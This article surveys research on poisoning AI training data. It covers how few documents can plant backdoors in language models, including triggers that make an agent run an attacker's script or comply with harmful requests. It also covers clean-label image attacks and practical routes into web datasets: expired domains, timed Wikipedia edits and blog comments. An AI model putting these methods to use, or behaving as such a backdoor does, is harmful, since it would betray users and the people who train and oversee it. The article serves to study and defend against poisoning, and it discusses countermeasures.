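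Poison meant to reduce a model's general quality faces the same opposition. Halder and colleagues trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted, and compared how well each pair predicted clean text. The damage followed an approximate power law in the poison rate, but the exponent differed from the 2 that the smooth theory predicts and changed with model size and training time. They propose that rare, extreme examples in the data cause this, and support the explanation with a simplified model. They used higher poison rates than backdoor studies usually do and didn't measure backdoors, so their result doesn't conflict with the claim that a hidden trigger needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples.

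### How correctly labelled poison works

Clean-label attacks can teach a model a wrong answer using correctly labelled examples, but they take more work than attacks that change the labels. In the logistic classifier, suppose the attacker adds the trigger to real speed-limit signs and leaves their labels alone. If the model already recognises such a sign with 99% confidence, the trigger is redundant, and the push on v is only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. A mislabelled stop sign gives a push of 0.99 when v is zero, which is 99 times as much. The attacker can restore some of the push by altering the pictures so that a person still sees a speed-limit sign but the model has trouble recognising it, which leaves the trigger as the easier clue.

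Feature collision uses a cat picture whose features nearly match those of the target dog, and it needs no trigger. If the trainer updates only the last layer of the network, the gradient for an example is (σ(z) − y) × f(x), where f(x) is its list of features. A cat picture with the dog's features and the label "cat" therefore gives the same gradient as the dog picture mislabelled "cat". With features scaled to length 1, the earlier arithmetic shows that about 56 updates at a learning rate of 0.1 would flip a prediction held with 99% confidence. That figure leaves out honest dog pictures, which share many features with the target and push the prediction back toward "dog". A well-chosen trigger avoids this opposing effect because honest pictures don't contain it.

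The match also tends to break if the trainer updates the whole network, because the features change. The attacker wants a set of altered pictures that produces the wrong answer after training, but testing each candidate set directly would take a full training run. Goldblum and colleagues describe two ways round this. MetaPoison simulates some training steps on many partly trained models and uses the results to adjust the pictures. This requires many graphics processors. Witches' Brew searches for small changes that make the gradient of the correctly labelled poison point in the same direction as the gradient of the target with the wrong label. Each training step that fits the poison then also moves the target towards the attacker's answer.

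According to Goldblum and colleagues, Witches' Brew was the first targeted poisoning attack to work on a network trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and it also worked against Google's commercial Cloud AutoML service. In a comparison they cite, Witches' Brew did best on CIFAR-10 with training from scratch, but Bullseye Polytope did better on Tiny-ImageNet. Bullseye Polytope is a form of feature collision that surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned pictures.

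## Does a larger training set dilute the poison?

Before 2025, studies of poisoned pretraining data usually gave the attacker a fixed share of the training set. As Souly and colleagues describe it, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data can plant several kinds of backdoor. If attackers need a fixed share, a larger dataset is harder to poison because they must supply more documents. At 0.1%, poisoning a dataset of 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Poisoning the 32 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4 would take about 19 million. But Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so their experiments couldn't show whether the required share stays fixed as the dataset grows.

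In the simplified single-pass calculation above, a larger training set doesn't weaken the poison, because extra clean data adds training steps as fast as it reduces the poison's share of the data. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published a test of this on real language models.

### 250 documents in 72 models

They trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained every version three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in total.

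The backdoor makes a model write gibberish when the trigger appears. To measure this, the researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A value of 20 means that the text is about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

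The rise exceeded 200 at every size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.007% of the smallest dataset and 0.00016% of the largest.

No fixed share of poisoned data explains these results. In the smallest dataset, 100 poisoned documents made up 0.0028% of the tokens and weren't enough. In the largest, 250 succeeded at about one-seventeenth of that share. The backdoor also tended to appear once a model had trained on a certain number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came between them. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for all the models overlapped throughout training.

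### Larger models or larger datasets?

However, the largest models were also trained on the largest datasets. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so a model with 13 billion weights may learn quickly enough to offset the dilution of the poison. Souly and colleagues cite *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning.

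Some of the runs varied the size of the training set while keeping the model size fixed. Models with 0.6 billion and 2 billion weights were each trained on three datasets, the largest four times the size of the smallest, and the attack worked about equally well on all three.

Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that used less compute and kept the model fixed. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers published its intermediate versions, and resumed its training for 300 steps. The data contained the English-to-German backdoor at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, runs had similar attack success rates, whatever their poison rate.

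They also fed batches made up entirely of poison to three versions of Pythia, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps. With the learning rate held equal, all three reached a high ASR after four such batches. Having already read four times as much clean text gave the latest version no visible protection. (Four batches hold 4,096 examples, many more than 250. That fits the earlier finding that densely packed poison is inefficient.)

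The fine-tuning experiments covered the widest range of dataset sizes. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. For every poisoned example, the dataset also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, and the remaining examples were harmless. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate (ASR). Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. In the language-switching version, 50 to 90 poisoned examples raised its ASR above 80% at dataset sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

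The word "near-constant" in the paper's title reflects a slight dilution in these fine-tuning runs. Souly and colleagues fitted curves on which the number of poisoned examples required grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. On those curves, an attacker needs three to five more examples when the dataset grows a hundredfold. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so the curves are a poor guide to what happens at trillions of tokens. The curve for the Pythia runs doesn't include dataset size.

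The learning rate made far more difference than the amount of clean data. On 1,000 examples, lowering GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate from 20 to 90. The single-pass formula correctly predicts an increase, but a sixteenfold one rather than the observed 4.5-fold.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

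Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name, the trigger. The 5,000 resulting examples contained no German words. After they fine-tuned a second copy on these examples, it never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the prompt included the name.

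Next they added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction about German. The fine-tuned model now answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that contained the name and to none of the prompts without it. Longer training doesn't explain the change, because the same number of steps on the poisoned examples alone produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

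Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple regression model. Suppose the tendency to answer in German is a + v, where a comes from the number-list task and v from the name. The task and the name always occur together in the poisoned examples, so the model can fit them with a high a and a low v. The test questions don't involve number lists, so a doesn't apply and the model answers in English. Clean number lists without the name lower a. The model can then fit the poisoned examples only if v is high, and v applies to any prompt that contains the name.

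The effect also appeared in an image classifier. The poison was 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each marked with a white patch and labelled "7". Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked digits from the same classes raised the share of other marked digits that the network classified as "7" from 9.8% to 60.5%.

This effect depends on the clean examples resembling the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data weakened it. It also required a minimum number of poisoned examples. In one experiment, 600 examples with outdated bird names made a model answer like someone from the 19th century, but 100 examples in a dataset of the same total size did very little. A web-scale pretraining set presumably already contains plenty of clean text that resembles the poison, so adding more may not help the attacker further. The result matters more for fine-tuning, where a trainer might test a suspect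 batch by training on it alone and find nothing wrong.

### Clean training after the poison

Clean data hinders the attack more when it comes after the poison. Souly and colleagues trained a nearly finished Pythia model on five batches of poison, then completed its original training schedule on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as long as the one before.

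Fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the ASR close to zero. Fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, brought Pythia's ASR almost to zero, and 100 such examples were enough to bring GPT-3.5 Turbo's below 30%. This second test favours the defender, however, because a real defender could write such examples only after learning that the hidden behaviour is a switch into German.

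Whether a backdoor survives later fine-tuning also seems to depend on the behaviour it triggers. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that produce gibberish survived, while most backdoors for harmful requests did not.

The 250-document result describes a simple backdoor, measured before the training that turns a raw model into a product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is much simpler than a complex policy such as stealing data, and that frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of behaviours and don't know whether complicated ones need more poisoned data. They also put the documents directly into the training set, so their experiments don't show how an outsider would get them there.

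The experiment also didn't test high ratios of training data to weights. None of its 72 models trained on more than about 40 tokens per weight, while Olmo 3 7B trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, or roughly 850 per weight. In that dataset, 250 documents would make up 0.000007% of the tokens, and the model is about half the size of the largest one in the experiment. If large models' quick learning offsets some of the dilution, a constant number of poisoned documents is most likely to stop being enough when a small model trains on a huge dataset.

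### A backdoor that has to survive later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour and included the later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, and turned them into agents that carry out a user's requests by running commands on a computer. The later training used only clean data, in three stages: example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice on command-line tasks that software could check. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, and the attacker could change that script at any time.

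They compared two triggers. The rare trigger is a string of characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to plant it where the agent will read it. The ordinary trigger is any file path containing a certain company's name, which someone working there might type during normal work.

The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poison. Some poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in prose, as if documenting a routine procedure. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the final success rate was 3.2% with conversations and 92.7% with prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chat data overwrites a copied response pattern more easily than something the model has learned as a fact.

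These are the results for prose documents at a poison rate of 0.1%, after all the later training:

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, any of 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try figure counts a prompt as a success if the agent issues the command at least once in 32 attempts. That measure suits an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger, but it overstates the danger of any single encounter. The successes also clustered. If the model with 1.7 billion weights had a uniform 10.9% chance of success per try, it would succeed at least once on about 97% of prompts, but the observed figure was 51.9%. Part of the clustering came from differences between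 training runs. Across three runs of that model, identical except for the random seed, the 32-try figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

All three models in the table received the same number of poisoned documents and the same share, so the table isolates the effect of model size but can't show whether clean data dilutes the poison. Even the size comparison is imperfect, because the smallest model had far more training relative to its capacity (167 tokens per weight) than the largest (25).

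### The same amount of poison, with different results

Hu and colleagues also lowered the poison rate for the 4-billion-weight model with the rare trigger. Their lowest rate was 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents totaling about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues used a similar amount, 420,000 tokens in 250 longer documents, and their gibberish backdoor worked thoroughly at the end of pretraining. But Hu and colleagues' agent, after its later training, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single tries. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor probably survived.

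A run with 50,000 documents, twenty times as many, scored only 0.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to noise, since their budget allowed only one run at each of these rates. In five runs with 250 documents, across the three model sizes, they found no successes after any stage of the later training. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, who measured an easier behaviour at an earlier stage, but it shows that 250 documents aren't enough for every backdoor.

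Three of the single runs come closer to a test of dilution. Each used 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, with a dataset sized to suit the model:

| Model size | Training tokens | Poison rate | Success in any of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The middle-sized model came first by a wide margin. The smallest should have come first if the poison rate decided the outcome, and the largest if the number of poisoned examples decided it and larger models learned more readily. Changing only the random seed moved the 4-billion-weight model's result between 3.8% and 20.0% at the 0.1% rate, so these three runs don't favour either explanation.

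### Why larger models kept less in another experiment

Graf and colleagues trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on about 40 tokens per weight. Their poison had no trigger and promoted one company over a rival, such as one aircraft maker over another. They tested for this preference by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to two statements that differed only in which company they favored. A model trained without the poison assigned the higher probability to the statement favoring the promoted company a little over half the time.

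At a poison rate of 0.1%, the poison raised that figure by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. After fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data, the smallest model kept a shift of 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect, while the two largest kept 0.9 and 2.6 points, less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the backdoor grew stronger with model size.

The type of behaviour is a likely reason for the difference. Clean fine-tuning data almost never contains a hidden trigger, so training on it does little to directly change the weights that respond to one. A preference without a trigger is part of how the model ordinarily answers questions, which chat fine-tuning is meant to change. A larger model may adopt the new way of answering more completely.

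The poison also differed in variety. Graf and colleagues drew on 40 short question-and-answer pairs for each rivalry. Assuming perhaps 50 tokens per pair, each pair would appear about 26,000 times when the poison made up 0.1% of the largest model's data. Hu and colleagues generated documents from 10,000 topics in 50 styles to make the rule carry over to new situations. Repeating the same 40 texts may teach something shallower. When Graf and colleagues removed the conversational labels from their texts, the effect on the largest model after fine-tuning disappeared.

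The two experiments also differed in measurement and in the role of later training. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-weight agent's success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, because the raw model hadn't yet learned the format in which it would receive requests. That stage revealed the backdoor as well as testing its durability. The preference was fully measurable from the start, so fine-tuning could only preserve or weaken it. Counting any success in 32 tries also magnifies a weak effect, while measuring a choice between two statements doesn't.

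The two studies also set their token budgets differently. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more data, both clean and poisoned, while Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount. The model sizes they tested barely overlap. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time in a single set of runs, so neither trend is safe to extend to models a hundred times larger.

### Which harms follow the count and which follow the rate

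The results of Graf and colleagues before fine-tuning contain a test of count against rate. They held the poison rate fixed as the datasets grew, so the amount of poison grew too. But a large dataset at a low rate sometimes contains about as much poison as a small one at ten times the rate. Multiplying out their figures gives four such pairs:

| Poison in the training data | Smaller model, higher rate | Larger model, lower rate |
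|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 tokens | 65 million weights, 0.01%: +9.5 points | 709 million weights, 0.001%: +11.1 points |
| About 560,000 tokens | 150 million weights, 0.01%: +16.0 points | 1.3 billion weights, 0.001%: +11.2 points |
| About 2.7 million tokens | 65 million weights, 0.1%: +18.6 points | 709 million weights, 0.01%: +17.6 points |
| About 5.6 million tokens | 150 million weights, 0.1%: +20.1 points | 1.3 billion weights, 0.01%: +18.7 points |

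In three of the four pairs, a tenfold difference in rate changed the effect by less than two points. But at a fixed rate of 0.001%, the effect rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. So the amount of poison predicts the planted preference better than its share of the training data does, even though there is no trigger. Very little clean text compares these companies in these terms, which would explain why it does so little to counter the poison. However, as in the main runs of Souly and colleagues, the larger models were trained on larger datasets, and their quicker learning may have hidden some dilution.

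A general loss of quality behaves differently, because all the clean text works against it. The power law that Halder and colleagues (September 2026) found for this loss has the form

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poison rate, the two P's are the perplexities on clean text of the models trained with and without poison, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent determines how much protection dilution gives. The smooth theory described earlier predicts a = 2. With a = 1, a tenth of the poison rate would do a tenth of the damage, and with a = 0.5 nearly a third.

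At a comparable point in training, the fitted exponents were higher for larger models. Halder and colleagues explain the exponents with a simplified regression problem in which the learning method caps the influence of extreme examples. A lower value of the parameter q means that very large values are more common. When each feature of the data has only a few clean examples, one poisoned example can dominate any feature it affects, and the poison rate determines only how many features are affected. The exponent is then q/(q + 2). When every feature has many clean examples, they outweigh the poison everywhere, and the exponent is 2 − 2/q. For q = 2, the two exponents are 0.5 and 1. Dilution therefore protects a model best on subjects that clean data covers well.

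Halder and colleagues caution that the power law may not hold at very small rates, and the link from this regression problem to language models depends on assumptions they describe as unproven. Each of their comparisons also used the same number of tokens for the clean and poisoned models, so the count and rate of poison rose together. The argument that general quality depends on the rate rather than the count therefore rests more on theory than on a direct test.

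If the number of poisoned documents stays at 250 while the dataset grows from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the poison rate falls by a factor of 43. General damage would fall by the same factor if it were proportional to the poison rate (an exponent of 1), and by a factor of about 6.6 if it were proportional to the square root of the rate (an exponent of 0.5). The gibberish backdoor, however, was just as strong in the model trained on the larger dataset.

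On this evidence, the number of poisoned documents predicts an attack's success better than their share of the training data when clean data contains little about the targeted behaviour, as with a hidden trigger or an obscure comparison between two brands. The share is the better predictor when the poison contradicts most of the data, as with general language ability or a well-known fact. Neither reliably predicts what survives later training, where the form of the poison and the size of the model have mattered more. A trainer who collects ten times as much web text can expect better protection against a general loss of quality, but the extra text has shown little benefit against a simple backdoor and, as Souly and colleagues point out, gives an attacker more places to put the same few documents.

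## Can a stranger get poisoned material into a training set collected from the web?

Souly and colleagues put their 250 poisoned documents directly into the training data. An outsider has to post documents on the web and hope that a trainer collects them, and most of what people post never reaches a training set. ExecutiveGov, a US news site, left out the collection step when it reported that attackers "need only to post 250 poisoned documents online" to plant a backdoor in a language model of any size.

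### From a web page to a training set

A program called a crawler collects the material by following links and saving the pages it finds. Many trainers use pages that Common Crawl has already saved. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, with three to five billion more added each month. Common Crawl doesn't collect pages that require a login, so it misses a lot of social media.

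Extraction software strips the code and menus from a saved page and keeps what looks like the main text. Filters then drop pages that are in the wrong language or badly written, deduplication removes copies, and some trainers have a model rewrite what is left. A stranger's text can disappear at any of these steps.

Makers of large image datasets often publish a list of web addresses instead of the pictures, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with a caption for each. Anyone who trains on it has to download the pictures themselves, sometimes years after LAION made the list.

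### Pictures that change after indexing

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can exploit this delay. Whoever controls a web address on the day of the download decides which picture the trainer receives. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. Carlini and colleagues call the attack split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and the trainer see different content at the same address.

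They found that expired domains hosted 0.71% of the pictures in LAION-400M. Not all of those domains were for sale, but at July 2023 prices an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, about 40,000 pictures, for no more than $60 a year. A new dataset is exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for under $1,000.

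The attack affects only trainers who download the dataset after the attacker has bought the domains. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering each with "not found". Over six months they found more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

The attacker can't change the captions, so he has to find pictures whose existing captions suit his purpose. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches images with text. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. A second version of the attack, meant to make a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

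They also searched for domains that had both a new owner and changed pictures, which would be a sign that somebody had already done this. They found none in LAION-400M, where they sampled a few thousand of the more than four million domains with changed pictures. In a smaller dataset they found one, whose new owner was serving advertisements.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

The second attack in the paper targets Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time will probably be gone before a trainer sees it. But Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so trainers use the full copies that it publishes twice a month. Each copy preserves whatever was on a page when it was copied, even if an editor corrects it a minute later.

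The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. Carlini and colleagues could use public records to predict when it would reach a given article, to within about 30 minutes in most cases. About 32% of the edits that editors eventually undid had lasted more than an hour. From these two findings, they estimate that well-timed edits would get into the copy for 6.5% of English articles. They call timing edits this way frontrunning, and they made no edits themselves.

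The estimate is cautious about timing but leaves out Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on vandals. At a 6.5% success rate, getting 250 bad edits into one copy would take about 3,800 attempts, and editors would probably notice vandalism on that scale. The attack better suits someone who wants to change a few particular articles.

Wikipedias in other languages are often more exposed. In 22 of the 35 that Carlini and colleagues examined, the attack would have reached a larger share of articles than in English. The median share was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so an attacker can more easily predict when an article will be copied. Training sets in those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

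### Hashes, delays and their adoption

Carlini and colleagues proposed a fix for each attack. To counter split-view poisoning, the dataset's maker publishes a cryptographic hash of every picture, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone changes a picture, its hash no longer matches, and the trainer's software discards the picture.

Six datasets, including LAION-400M, had added hashes by the 2024 version of the paper. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they logged. However, three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes, and hashes protect only the trainers who check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

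A practical reason to leave the check off is that websites often resize or recompress their pictures, which makes harmless pictures fail it. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A strict check would throw away the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

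Wikipedia could protect its copies by processing articles in random order, or by holding each copy back and applying corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a random order spread over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the 2024 version of the paper mentions no change to the copying procedure.

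Neither fix protects Common Crawl much. An ordinary web page has no trusted earlier version to compare it with, and no community of editors reviews the whole web.

### Comments on other people's websites

Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who owns no websites but posts comments on other people's. They took pages from a recent Common Crawl archive, replaced the real comments with poisoned ones in their saved copies, and ran these copies through the extraction and filtering software used for Dolma 3. The table shows what happened to a million pages at each step.

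| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The last three steps together let through 5.5% of pages, and 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% is about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Deduplication made no difference, because it compares whole pages and the pages were all different.

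An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, which automated software could manage.

That figure is probably too low. The 3.4% counts pages where Graf and colleagues detected comments, whether or not a stranger could add one. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comment systems, only 23% accepted comments without an account. An attacker who could use only those would have to try more than 800,000 pages. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some of the comments before the crawler revisited the page.

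The comments were also very short, averaging 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, rather than just the number of documents, the attacker needs 8,400 surviving comments and has to try more than six million pages. Neither study tested whether 250 short comments are as effective as 250 long documents.

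But 0.13% is an average over random pages, and an attacker can choose where to post. The filters seem to respond mainly to the page around the comment. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than poisoned pages, which passed 5.5% of the time. Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise the comments to get them past the filters, but their survival rate didn't rise significantly. Since the filters score whole pages, a comment of a few dozen words probably makes little difference.

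Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But to poison that much of the archive, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, which would be more than 100 million pages for a single month's crawl.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements doesn't work as a way to get poisoned text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to put text on thousands of websites. They examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl doesn't run it.

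Some crawlers do run that code, so Graf and colleagues collected 10,000 of the pages again with a full browser. Most of the advertisements now loaded, but in separate frames that browsers isolate from the main page. Only 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, and none of it came from an advertiser. It was either Google's suggestions of related topics or stray code. These results cover automated advertising networks but not sponsored articles, which a website publishes as part of its own text.

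A model may then rewrite the text that passes the filters, which tends to remove crude poison but keep plausible false claims. In Graf and colleagues' test, gibberish survived on only 1.2% of pages. When the poison was meant to make a model trained on it answer harmful requests, the harmful text survived 70.0% of the time but its trigger survived only 6.7% of the time, so most copies would not work as a backdoor.

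### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison their own work to resist AI companies. Nightshade, a tool for artists, alters pictures in ways that people hardly notice but that make them harder for an AI system to learn from. The principle is close to feature collision, in that a generator trained on enough altered pictures of one thing may start drawing another. SoylentNews' *Is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, a repost of an article from The Conversation, describes pictures treated with Nightshade as unusable for training. That is too strong, because a trainer can still download and use them. The article adds that the legal position of people who poison data is unclear and that US or UK computer-misuse laws may apply.

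A more openly hostile project, Poison Fountain, began in January 2026. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project gives website owners links to faulty computer code, which they can hide in their pages for crawlers to find. An unnamed source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. Landymore writes that it is not yet known how many websites will take part or whether AI companies can easily remove the material.

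TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement whose supporters want to flood the internet with misleading text. The tools and the calls to use them are real, but none of these three articles gives evidence that they have made a commercial model worse or affected live web search. Nightshade's changes to a picture probably wouldn't affect live search, because they work by changing what a model learns.

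A vast amount of working code also dilutes the movement's faulty code. Protesters would need three to five million pages every month to supply even 0.1% of the pages that Common Crawl adds.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish propaganda in dozens of languages. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counts about 90 sites and more than six million articles. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, found the sites so unpleasant to use that it concluded people weren't the main audience. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes the network as "almost certainly intended" to influence chatbots.

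The articles can influence a chatbot through its training data or through web search. If they are in the training data, they may change the model's weights, and the effect can last until the developer trains the model further or replaces it. If the chatbot searches the web to answer a question, it may find an article and repeat the claim without any change to its weights. That effect ends when the search stops returning the page.

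NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots in 2025. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports that they repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of cases, and that seven of them cited its articles as sources. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presents the findings as evidence that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data. But a chatbot that cites a particular article probably found it through a search. To show an effect on training, NewsGuard would have had to ask the same questions with search turned off, and ideally compare the answers with those of a model trained without the articles.

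Later tests also mostly examine live answers. Volny's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the network in two of 30 queries. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a different Russian organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbot users in the EU see at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate combines survey results, population figures and search trends, so it is much less certain than a direct count.

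The best evidence about training comes from DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl, which found Pravda articles in the archive and "further signs of LLM ingestion". The audit shows that the articles reach the first stage of the process, but not that they pass a particular company's filters or change its models' output. Even if Common Crawl held all six million articles, they would make up about 0.002% of its pages. The evidence about dilution suggests that this share would do little to spread a claim that thousands of other pages contradict, but it might be enough to spread an invented story about an obscure local politician.

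Training data in small languages is less protected. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that openly state-controlled media made up 17.8% of the Uyghur web data in FineWeb, a large training dataset made from Common Crawl. A government can reach that share through ordinary publishing, without disguising anything.

There is also evidence that Russian organisations are deliberately trying to get material into training sets. In *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, Lautman describes leaked documents, reported by Bloomberg, in which the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions, plans to create reference websites for AI companies to collect. One operation aimed at Germany called for more than 200,000 web pages. The documents are evidence that the agency intended to influence models, but such a plan can easily fail.

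### How much protection filtering gives

According to InternetUA, OpenAI responded to the Demos study by saying that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources, filters harmful content and works to detect covert influence campaigns. TechRadar similarly argues that companies clean and review training data long before they use it, so poisoning a commercial model takes much more than one misleading paragraph on Wikipedia.

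Graf and colleagues' tests of filters partly support this. The filters removed about 95% of the pages whose poisoned comments had survived extraction, so an attacker would have to post about 18 times as many comments. But they also removed about 93% of comparable pages with their original comments, so they were not detecting the poison itself. Graf and colleagues tested only one public set of filters, and commercial developers may have better ones. Graf and colleagues suggest that trainers could also remove comments during text extraction or filter them separately from the rest of the page.

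A trainer who knows where the propaganda comes from can block its source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered other Russian-language text by topic. Blocking takes little effort and works well against known addresses.

A blocklist works less well once the claims have spread to other sites. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained reviewers labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported Russian propaganda. A blocklist missed most of the results that did, because many came from mainstream websites. The best language model did better by classifying the text itself, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no missed propaganda and no false alarms. These were search results, but a filter for training data would face the same difficulty.

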